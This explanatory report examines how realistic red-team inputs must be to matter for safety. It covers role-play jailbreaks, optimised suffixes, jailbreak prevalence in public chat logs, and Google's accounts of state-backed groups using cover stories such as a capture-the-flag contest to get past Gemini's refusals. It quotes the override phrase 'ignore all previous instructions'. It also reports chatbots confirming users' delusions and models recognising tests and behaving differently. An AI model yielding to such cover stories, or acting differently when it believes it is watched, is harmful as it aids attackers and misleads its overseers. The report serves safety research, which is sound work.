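# How Realistic Must Automated Red-Team Inputs Be to Matter for Safety?

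## What does it mean for a red-team input to be realistic?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. The term spread to computer security and from there to AI. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Red teaming a chatbot mostly means sending it messages until it produces something its developer does not want.

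Red-team inputs range from questions that any user might ask to strings of symbols that no person would write and that a computer found by searching. Developers have limited time to fix failures, and researchers disagree about how much a failure on a string of symbols should count. Both sides appeal to realism, but they often mean different things by it.

### Red teaming by people and by machines

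Early red teaming of language models relied largely on people. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic released 38,961 attacks that people had made on its models. Although people wrote them, these attacks are not a sample of ordinary use. Feffer and colleagues note that some participants, working against a time limit, kept returning to topics where harmful output came easily. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study based on 28 long interviews, describes people who attack chatbots for their own reasons. They probe a model's limits by hand and without malice, using tricks such as placing a request inside a fictional story.

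In automated red teaming, software writes the test inputs. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which one language model writes questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) picks out the harmful answers. The target was a large DeepMind chatbot. The attacking model was first prompted for things to ask someone, and 3.7% of the half a million questions it wrote (18,444) drew offensive replies. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies, and the rate rose above 40%. By that point 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it kept asking variations of what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

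Newer attackers are more flexible. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes one that takes a goal in plain language, such as getting the target to write malware, and produces attacks for it even if its training included no similar goal.

### Refusals and the ways around them

Much red teaming tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. In refusal training, developers teach a model to recognise these requests and decline them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this training as the most common way to prevent harmful outputs, but one that can be shallow and brittle. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from refusal training to the method of *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards whatever help the model can safely give.

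A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose. In a role-play jailbreak, as NIST explains, the user tells the model to adopt a persona whose behaviour conflicts with its safety rules. A well-known example is the "Do Anything Now" persona. Others are optimised strings, produced by a search algorithm that tries many combinations of characters and keeps those that make the model more likely to comply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) used such a search to find a suffix that works when added to the end of many different harmful requests.

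### Three inputs

The first input is a question about salt. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* describes a man who said ChatGPT had told him bromide could stand in for chloride, so he replaced all the sodium chloride in his diet with sodium bromide. Three months later he arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, which draws on the case study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, adds that he was hallucinating and describes bromism as a psychiatric disorder that has been uncommon for decades. The account of the conversation is the man's own, but his doctors put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5 and also got an answer that included bromide. ChatGPT said that context matters, but it gave no specific health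 warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know.

The second input is a role-play jailbreak that a user has copied from a forum. It runs to several paragraphs, sets up a character with no rules, and ends with the only line the user wrote, a request that the model would normally refuse.

The third is a harmful request in one plain sentence, followed by a nonsense suffix that a program found. The suffix consists of word fragments, stray punctuation, and what might be bits of computer code.

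### Scores and attackers

Testers usually summarise a run of attacks with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as having produced the forbidden output. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and the choice affects the rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which used such a rate. They then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers, drawn from two Llama models with optimised suffixes. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. It was 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other according to one researcher's hand labels.

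A judge that only looks for refusal phrases will score a harmless joke as a successful attack. *How (not) to hack AI?*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many benchmarks also don't match what developers' current safety policies require, so a high score may partly reflect models becoming more permissive.

An attack success rate doesn't measure how often people send the inputs, even if every judge agrees on the rate. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 12.1% for a new language model with its extended reasoning switched off, compared with 59.4% for its predecessor. The test used 224 hostile Korean prompts that the developer's annotators wrote or gathered at an in-house event, so this large improvement can't be used to estimate how many Korean users will receive a harmful answer.

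For deliberate attacks, realism depends partly on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, knowledge and resources they have. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) lists questions that decide whether a threat model is realistic, including how many malicious users there are, what they stand to gain, how much computing power they have, and whether they can keep querying the model to look for weak spots. Access ranges from white-box, where the attacker can read the model's weights (the numbers set by training), to black-box, where they can only send messages and read the replies. Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming work differs widely in the threat model it assumes, and that some of it specifies none.

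### Four meanings of "realistic"

An input can be realistic in at least four senses. It may look like human writing. It may be likely to appear among the messages a deployed model receives. Real attackers may be able to produce it. Or the model may be unable to tell it from real use.

Another input helps to distinguish these. It is a fluent message, several sentences long, in which a search program chose every detail, including the user's job and the order of the clauses, because those exact details make the model fail.

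| Input | Looks like human writing | Likely in deployment | Within reach of real attackers | Hard for the model to tell from real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt question | Yes | Yes | No attacker involved | Yes |
| Forum jailbreak | Fluent but odd | Yes, while the text circulates | Yes, by copying | Yes, since users send the same text |
| Request with nonsense suffix | No | Seldom | Yes, with skill or a published string | Doubtful |
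| Fluent, over-specific message | Yes | Almost never | Yes, with a search program | Depends on the scenario |

Perez and colleagues treated two of these senses as one when they asked for well-formed language so that their test questions would be "representative of failures that users may encounter". This does little harm for questions as plain as theirs, but it is a mistake for over-specific messages. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, object that methods which optimise single prompts find highly tuned ones that are unlikely to appear even in a large deployment. The bad behaviour also depends on the precise wording, so a user who sends something similar may well get a good answer.

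The forum jailbreak has the opposite mismatch. Hardly anyone would write to a chatbot that way unprompted, but thousands of people can paste the same text word for word. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, may detect gibberish, but it doesn't measure how many people are likely to paste a text.

The number of failures an input causes for users is how often they send it multiplied by how often the model fails on it, so a prompt that makes the model fail every time causes none if nobody sends it. If a chatbot receives a billion messages, and one in ten million is a question it answers badly half the time, then a hundred people ask the question and about fifty get a bad answer.

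A whole test set can also be unlikely, even when each question in it is plausible. A person might well ask a chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, but a set in which 78% of the questions mention invisibility doesn't resemble real traffic. DeepMind's 40% failure rate on that set therefore doesn't predict how often users would see failures. The earlier 3.7% rate doesn't either, because those questions were small talk generated by a language model.

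Whether an attacker can reach an input depends on the effort required, which can change quickly. The usual search for a suffix requires white-box access to some model, but not necessarily the one under attack, because NIST points out that strings found on openly released models can transfer to closed ones. Once somebody posts a working suffix, using it takes no more skill than using the forum jailbreak. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker who holds a model's weights doesn't need a suffix, since a little further training can generally break the model's safeguards. A string that is a plausible threat to a closed chatbot could therefore be pointless against an open model.

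In the last sense, an input is realistic if the model doesn't take it for a test. Models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem among the main limits of current testing. An invented office drama with an obvious villain may be fluent and plausible and still look like a test to the model. Real users do send the forum jailbreak, so its strangeness alone is poor evidence of a test.

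### What will happen, and what could be made to happen

One position is that developers should test for the failures that users will actually meet or attackers will provoke, because developers cannot fix everything and these are the failures that cause damage. The ICML abstract leans toward this view. It accepts that worst-case attacks deserve study, but argues that they take up a disproportionate share of the literature, with little attention to whether the jailbreaks discovered are relevant to real safety problems.

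The opposing position is that developers should test for failures that someone could cause. Attackers search for inputs that work, so past messages are a weak guide to what they will find next. NIST gives this view some support when it warns that current evaluations "may underestimate vulnerabilities accessible to actors with more time, resourcing, or luck".

Many researchers have two goals when they test a model before release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe these as stressing the model in very unlikely situations and estimating how often it will misbehave once people are using it. They think deliberately difficult prompts remain crucial for the stress test but are poor for estimating how often the model will misbehave.

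Accidents and misuse may need different answers. Rahn and colleagues distinguish users who try to get harmful content out of a model from unwitting users who run into it. The man with the salt question was not trying to make the model fail, and in cases like his, the number of people who ask such questions matters a great deal. Someone misusing a model chooses an input because the model fails on it, and may need only one that works, however rare it was in past logs.

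A jailbreak shared on a forum can be both adversarial and ordinary, because users send it on purpose but it can be common enough to appear in a sample of everyday traffic. Sending one does not prove that a user wants to do harm. The people interviewed for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* were testing limits, though someone planning a crime would have had little reason to agree to an interview.

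## What do people send to chatbots, and how often does harm follow?

Researchers study everyday chatbot use through query logs, which record what people typed and what the chatbot answered. Companies hold vast logs but seldom publish them, so much outside research relies on two public collections begun in 2023. Researchers built both by offering free access to chatbots online and keeping the conversations.

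### Two public logs

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice that the researchers could collect and publish their chats. From April 2023 through April 2024, the researchers collected just over a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. Conversations averaged two and a half exchanges. Slightly over half of the messages were in English, and the next most common languages were Chinese and Russian.

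The other collection comes from a website for comparing models. Between April and August 2023, visitors could chat with one of 25 models or with two of them side by side. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released a million of these conversations, from about 210,000 IP addresses, in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*.

Zhao and colleagues used two automatic classifiers, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool, to count toxic messages in WildChat. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of user turns (single messages from a user) and 6.58% of chatbot turns, but both flagged only 3.73% of user turns. The researchers checked messages that only one had flagged and judged most of them toxic, so 10.46% is probably closer to the true rate for user turns than 3.73%.

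The moderation tool alone flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample of 1,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It flagged 0.53% in Open Assistant, a set of crowdsourced prompts, and almost nothing in Dolly, a set of prompts written by experts. Prompts written for a dataset evidently differ from what anonymous visitors write.

Toxicity isn't the same as harm, though. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user turns that the moderation tool flagged were sexual, and an adult who asks for an erotic story may not be harmed by getting one. The tool's other categories were harassment, hate, violence and self-harm. Bad dietary advice fits none of these categories, so the tool could have missed the bromide conversation.

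Zhao and colleagues also counted uses of the seven most prominent jailbreaks in WildChat. Many users had pasted exact copies of text circulating online. An attempt counted as a success if either classifier flagged the reply. The last column below is the number of uses multiplied by the success rate.

| Jailbreak | Uses | Users | Success rate | Flagged replies (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 61.82% | 2,413 |
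| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 15.83% | 370 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68.34% | 1,151 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 65.91% | 582 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 60.78% | 248 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38.42% | 137 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71.16% | 195 |

The seven prompts account for 9,845 uses, which is less than 1% of conversations even if each use was in a separate conversation. JailMommy had the highest success rate, but Narotica produced about twelve times as many flagged replies because people used it so much more. Narotica's 211 users sent it more than 18 times each on average. The low rate for Do Anything Now may partly reflect the scoring, because the classifiers mostly flag sexual content, which several of the other prompts ask for. A user who got malware out of Do Anything Now would have succeeded without either classifier flagging the reply.

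These figures are historical and don't measure success rates against current models. The share of toxic replies fell sharply after June 2023, while Zhao and colleagues were still collecting data, and they attribute the drop to an OpenAI update that month.

What people send also varies with the model. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the moderation tool flagged a user's message in 3% of conversations with one version of Vicuna, an open model, and in 23% with a larger version. The smaller version was the site's default, so casual visitors probably account for much of its traffic, while people who sought out the larger one may have had a specific purpose. A few busy users or scripts could also produce this pattern. Either way, a log from one model does not reliably predict what another will receive.

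### Who and what the logs leave out

Free, anonymous services attract people who want to test them. Zheng and colleagues say that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the same conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. WildChat's creators suspect that anonymity drew in more toxic content, and note that users had shared the link on Reddit. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakHunter*, say jailbreak attempts are typically more frequent on such platforms than on ChatGPT, but give no figures.

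Asking for consent probably has the opposite effect on private conversations, making them less common. Someone in a mental-health crisis has good reason not to describe it just after being asked twice for permission to publish the chat. The logs may therefore overstate how often people attack chatbots and understate how often they confide in them.

A later release of WildChat, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared it with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream consumer chatbot. They followed about 12,000 Copilot users over six months of 2024 and drew a random sample of 175,000 conversations. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat but 3.5% in Copilot, and programming made up 14.5% in WildChat but 5.1% in Copilot. Travel,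 shopping and home repairs were rarer in WildChat.

Individual Copilot users barely changed their habits over those six months, but newcomers used the chatbot differently, so the overall traffic changed. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% of conversations to 49%. The deployment distribution, meaning the range of inputs a released model receives and how often each kind occurs, can therefore shift considerably even if existing users do nothing new, and a log that was accurate when collected can go out of date.

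Much of the later WildChat traffic appears to be automated. Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations share its first 500 characters. By this definition, 39% of WildChat-4.8M is templated. The most common template, an instruction to act as a playful character called Zexy in a gaming chat group, opens about 200,000 conversations. Because this traffic surged after September 2024, they excluded the later data from their main comparison.

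Three of the ten most common templates contain "ignore all previous instructions", a phrase often used in attacks on chatbots. In these templates, it introduces requests to write about films or process job advertisements. A researcher who searched the log for that phrase to find attacks would get about 73,000 conversations that look harmless.

Better classifiers make mistakes too. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but Zheng and colleagues found many harmful ones it had missed. They built a small test mostly from such misses, on which a newer version of the tool scored 0.36 out of 1 and GPT-4 scored 0.71. People also disagree about how to label conversations. When Hicke and Tomlinson each labelled 300 WildChat conversations by whether the chatbot had completed the user's task, they agreed on only 62%, partly because some users had only said "Hi".

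AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs or browsing the web, are mostly missing from these logs. Much of what an agent reads comes from files, web pages and other software, so records of chats on a public web page are little help in predicting which of those inputs will make the agent fail.

### Ordinary messages are untidy

Real messages are often messier than the questions in a test set. One WildChat user wrote about "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". Another asked in Chinese how to write the introduction to a paper, but left the word "introduction" in English. A third asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed and then, in the next message, asked for PHP code for a page that splits a bill.

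Message length also varies widely. The average user message was 296 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) in WildChat, compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The standard deviation in WildChat was 1,609 tokens, so some messages must have been many times longer than the average. People pasting in whole documents, programs or error logs would produce such a spread. In one common template in WildChat-4.8M, users supply a list of data objects from a recipe and ask for a French translation of the text inside them.

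An input can be natural without being well-formed prose. A developer who pastes 300 lines of server output under the words "why broken" has sent an ordinary message. A test set restricted to well-formed questions, such as the one DeepMind's researchers generated in 2022, leaves out many messages like this and any failures that depend on them.

### Harm to people who attack nothing

The toxicity figures from public logs don't measure how often conversations like the one about bromide go wrong. Companies can search their own traffic for this kind of harm, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published estimates.

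OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, as Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes. On that basis, 0.07% comes to 560,000 people a week and 0.15% to 1.2 million. OpenAI has since reported 1.2 billion weekly users, which would raise the two counts to 840,000 and 1.8 million if the percentages had stayed the same. The user count may be too high because one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out.

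OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain none about nine times out of ten, so testing can easily miss them.

It is also hard to measure how often users show signs of psychosis, because such signs are rare. If seven in every 10,000 users show them, a classifier that finds all seven but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about ten people by mistake, more than the seven it correctly flags. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases.

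Even a perfect count would only show how many people were in possible distress, and many of them would have been unwell without a chatbot. Estimating harm also requires knowing how often ChatGPT answers them badly. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut inadequate replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in real traffic, but it doesn't give the original rate. On a set of more than 1,000 hard test conversations, the updated model behaved as intended 92% of the time and its predecessor 27%. OpenAI picked those conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so multiplying 560,000 by the remaining 8% wouldn't tell us how many people received bad answers.

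Other researchers started with people who already had delusions or psychosis. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study at a large medical centre in which 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis of delusional users' chats, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced the users' beliefs. Because they started with this group, the studies can't give a rate for all users, but they are evidence that the failure happens and of who may be most vulnerable to it.

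Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to measuring such a rate. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One model first screened out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and chats in which the user showed malicious intent. A stronger model then rated the rest for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, takes over their moral judgments, or leads them to act against their own values.

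The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. They found signs that a user had actually taken on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships over conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and came back to express regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

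Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual distortion are probably a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. The rates could also be too high. The rating model came within one step of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four steps, so a moderate case rated as severe would still count as agreement. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise. The figures also cover only one company's users, and other chatbots may do better or worse.

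The differences between topics are large enough to remain despite considerable error in the estimates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of the traffic. A tester who samples conversations in proportion to use will therefore spend much of their effort on software development, where this kind of harm is rarest.

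These failures also tend to build up gradually. In the most common pattern, a user asks Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude agrees, and the user returns with a larger one. Some of the worst conversations lasted 50 or more exchanges. Each message may look unremarkable, so a test that grades one reply to one prompt could easily miss the problem. Only 3.7% of WildChat conversations went past ten exchanges, so it is a limited source of examples.

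User complaints are also an unreliable warning. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

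## How common are jailbreak attempts, and what do real attackers use?

The seven best-known jailbreaks accounted for less than 1% of conversations in WildChat. Other estimates are much higher, mainly because researchers have counted different things. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) asked people whether they had ever tried to get past a refusal. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) counted conversations in which the user's side scored as toxic. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected prompts that people had posted online for others to use.

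| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Under 1% of conversations | Uses of seven well-known jailbreaks |
| Creo and colleagues | About 5% of conversations | Conversations with a toxic user, in six public collections |
| Shen and colleagues | 9% of shared prompts | Prompts marked as jailbreaks on forums and prompt-sharing sites |
| Grosse and Ebert | About 25% of weekly users | People who had ever tried to get an answer a chatbot had refused |

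None of these figures tells a developer what share of the messages to a mainstream chatbot are jailbreak attempts.

### Who tries, and why

Grosse and Ebert began with 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least weekly, and the final sample contained 906 of these regular users. Because people may jailbreak a chatbot without calling it that, the researchers first asked whether a chatbot had ever refused a task. They then asked only those who said yes whether they had tried to get the answer anyway.

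Of the 351 people who had encountered a refusal, 231 had tried to get past it. They did so for entertainment, out of curiosity about the chatbot's limits, or because they wanted the information, and these motives were about equally common. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

This definition of jailbreaking is broad, since someone who reworded a refused question once counts the same as someone who pasted in a forum jailbreak every day. Grosse and Ebert themselves suggest that "exploring a new technology" may better describe what most of these people were doing.

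The survey figure is also compatible with the much lower one from WildChat. Someone who pushed past a refusal in one of 200 conversations counts as a jailbreaker in the survey, but only one of their 200 conversations would count as a jailbreak in a log.

### A few writers and many copiers

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord chat servers, and prompt-sharing websites. They identified 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks, mostly by relying on users' own tags. That percentage depends heavily on where they looked, since some sources existed only to share jailbreaks, while more than half of all the prompts came from one general website, FlowGPT.

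The study is more informative about who writes jailbreaks. The 1,405 prompts came from 803 accounts, and 79% of those accounts shared only one jailbreak. Only 28 accounts continued sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine each.

Most jailbreaks also had few variants and were short-lived. The researchers grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families, and 91% of these had fewer than nine prompts. These small families typically lasted 42 days and involved two accounts. The 11 larger families lasted 208 days on average and reached seven sources.

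Some users tried to keep their jailbreaks secret to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and the researchers found its users asking each other not to post the prompts publicly.

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited. They took five prompts from each of the 11 larger families and asked every question five times with each prompt, for a total of 107,250 tests per model. Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days.

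Such rates are not entirely due to the jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, partly because the prohibited uses included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying. The average across all the jailbreaks tested was 69%.

These results are now dated. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate rose from 48% to 86%. At that time, an attacker whose copied jailbreak had stopped working could often get it working again by rewording it, without any search program.

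Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, studied how quickly jailbreaks change. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month of data, and did not retrain it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Retraining a detector every week on its own guesses cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless message in a thousand. This kind of self-training only works if new attacks resemble old ones, so most of the jailbreaks in the dataset must have changed gradually.

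The dataset is partly a reconstruction, though. For some of the jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues used archived copies of a website where visitors voted on prompts, and sampled each day's attacks in proportion to the votes. A prompt with many votes wasn't necessarily one that people used often.

They also reused the prompts from *Do Anything Now*, but relabelled them because they considered the original labels inaccurate. Shen and colleagues had asked three people to check 400 prompts and reported that the three agreed with one another almost perfectly, but that agreement doesn't show that the users' tags were right.

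### Are jailbreaks more complex than ordinary messages?

If successful attacks required unusual skill, we might expect jailbreak text to look unusual. Creo and colleagues tested this on 2,224,629 conversations, mostly from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with some from two red-teaming events at the hacker convention DEF CON. They ran their comparisons on a subsample of 103,981.

There is no agreed measure of text complexity, so the study used a dozen. Some are simple, such as the number of words, the school grade needed to read the text, and the variety of its vocabulary (the number of different words divided by the total). Another is how far a compression program can shrink the text, since repetitive writing shrinks more. A small language model also gave each message a score closely related to perplexity. Other measures covered how well one turn follows from the last and how many people and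 things a reader has to keep in mind.

With so many messages, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, so the researchers focused on the size of the difference, which they measured with Cliff's delta. For two messages drawn at random, one from each group, delta is the probability that the first scores higher minus the probability that it scores lower. It is 0 when neither group tends to score higher and 1 or −1 when the groups' scores don't overlap.

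They compared normal conversations, successful jailbreaks and unsuccessful jailbreaks on every measure, making 36 comparisons. In 33 of them, delta was within 0.15 of zero, which they considered too small to matter. The largest delta was 0.20, for length. Ignoring ties, this means a random message from one group would be longer than a random message from the other about 60% of the time.

Creo and colleagues conclude that people who write jailbreaks are "stuck" close to the complexity of normal conversation. They therefore doubt the common view that attackers and developers are in an escalating arms race.

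The study identified jailbreaks by toxicity, which is a poor proxy. It labelled a conversation a jailbreak attempt if the user's side scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and a successful one if the chatbot's side did too. It ignored intent because intent is hard to measure in logs. This method would miss someone who politely asks for malware and gets it, and would count someone who swears at the chatbot over a broken spreadsheet as a failed jailbreaker. Since most of the flagged messages in WildChat were sexual, a large part of the "jailbreak" group may be people asking for erotica. The study therefore shows only that toxic messages are about as complex as other messages.

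The classifier could also miss a harmful request with a nonsense suffix if the request itself was polite. Even if it labeled a few hundred of these, they would hardly change a comparison between groups of many thousands.

The evidence on change over time is mixed as well. In WildChat, Creo and colleagues found that the complexity of users' messages stayed roughly constant. Shen and colleagues found that shared jailbreaks grew longer during 2023, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI released updates. They averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times the length of other shared prompts. Both findings could be right, because the people who write jailbreaks for others may respond to every update while the much larger number of people who send toxic messages keep writing them the same way.

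Nor do these measures capture how clever an attack is. Claiming to be a student takes one short, plain sentence.

### What state-backed and criminal users do

Companies that run chatbots employ threat-intelligence teams, who track hacking groups and look for them among the companies' users. Google has published several reports on how these groups use its chatbot, Gemini.

The first, Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), describes jailbreak attempts as "basic and based on publicly available prompts". According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, groups backed by more than 20 countries had used Gemini but hadn't found any novel techniques. Fortune (2025) reported that one group tried several public jailbreaks to get malicious Python code. Such attempts were a minority, and much of the other activity was research on targets such as US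 military organisations and South Korean nuclear plants.

By November 2025, some groups were inventing cover stories. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a group linked to China that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already broken into. When Gemini declined, the group said it was playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking game used for training, and Gemini gave it useful information. After that, the group began many of its requests with the same story. An Iranian group, Temp.Zagros, posed as a student finishing a university project or someone writing a paper on cybersecurity.

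Google points out that the contest questions would have been harmless if a real contestant had asked them. Teaching the model to recognise odd text won't fix this failure because the questions look ordinary, and refusing everyone who mentions a contest would mostly block real contestants.

The cover stories in the 2026 reports are similar. In Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), the Chinese group APT31 claims to be a security researcher trying out a new tool and asks for help testing specific targets in the United States. In the May 2026 edition, another group tells Gemini to act as a router security expert. Google calls this "persona-driven jailbreaking" and considers it simple. It doesn't always work. Gemini refused to build prohibited tools for one Chinese group that was using it several days a week.

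Attackers have put more effort into getting access. The May report describes criminals who register accounts automatically and cycle through them to use the best models anonymously and avoid usage limits. These attackers can easily replace a banned account. A realistic threat model for a public chatbot should therefore include attackers who can keep trying new wordings, even if each wording is simple.

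Other attackers pay someone else to do the jailbreaking. An underground service called Xanthorox claimed to have its own model, but Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Customers of such services don't have to write jailbreaks, so the typical criminal's skill is a poor guide to the quality of the attacks a model will face.

Attackers often don't need a jailbreak. Google says they mostly use language models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does. In 2025, the Russian group APT28 attacked Ukrainian targets with malware that sent requests to an openly released model, Qwen2.5-Coder. The malware requested commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents to a folder, and an office administrator might request much the same thing.

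Some attacks are visible only across many messages. Google identified a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy Gemini's reasoning ability into another model. The prompts covered a wide range of tasks, and a tester who read them one at a time might well see nothing wrong.

By autumn 2026, criminal and state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks, according to Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes attackers moving beyond basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work together without supervision.

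Mancini (2026) reported in The Hill that John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat-intelligence group, said these attacks don't rely on "groundbreaking methods" but exploit unfixed flaws faster and on a larger scale. He was talking about breaking into computer systems, not getting past a model's refusals, but automation matters for both. When people write the prompts, testers can reasonably ask what a person would bother to type. But an agent can write a thousand cover stories and keep the ones that work, which is a crude form of optimisation, although the results still read like ordinary prose.

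### Does anyone use optimised strings?

Documented cases of attackers using optimised strings on deployed chatbots are hard to find. The jailbreaks Google quotes are all in plain language. This fits the view that such strings are mainly a research tool, but most of the evidence is indirect.

Piet and colleagues left optimised attacks out of their dataset because they considered them less common, resource-intensive to run, and dependent on expertise. They made this assumption to limit the study, so citing the dataset as evidence that such attacks are rare would be circular. To test whether one of their detectors could catch optimised suffixes, they used methods that researchers had published.

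Grosse and Ebert likewise suggest that ordinary users may not rely on heavy optimisation, and that real attacks may use simpler tricks. They asked survey participants whether and why they had tried to get past a refusal, but not how, so the survey can't show whether this is true.

They are plausible, however, because a string search takes effort and the result may still fail on the model the attacker cares about. The group that pretended to be in a contest was refused once, then got what it wanted by changing its story. As long as that works, few attackers have a reason to run a search.

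A company could also find nonsense suffixes fairly easily by measuring the perplexity of incoming messages, whereas a false claim to be a student looks like a true one. If these optimised strings were common, threat-intelligence teams would probably have noticed and reported them. Their absence from the published cases is some evidence that they are rare on the big commercial chatbots, though it isn't evidence about attacks on models that people run themselves.

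### Instructions planted in files and web pages

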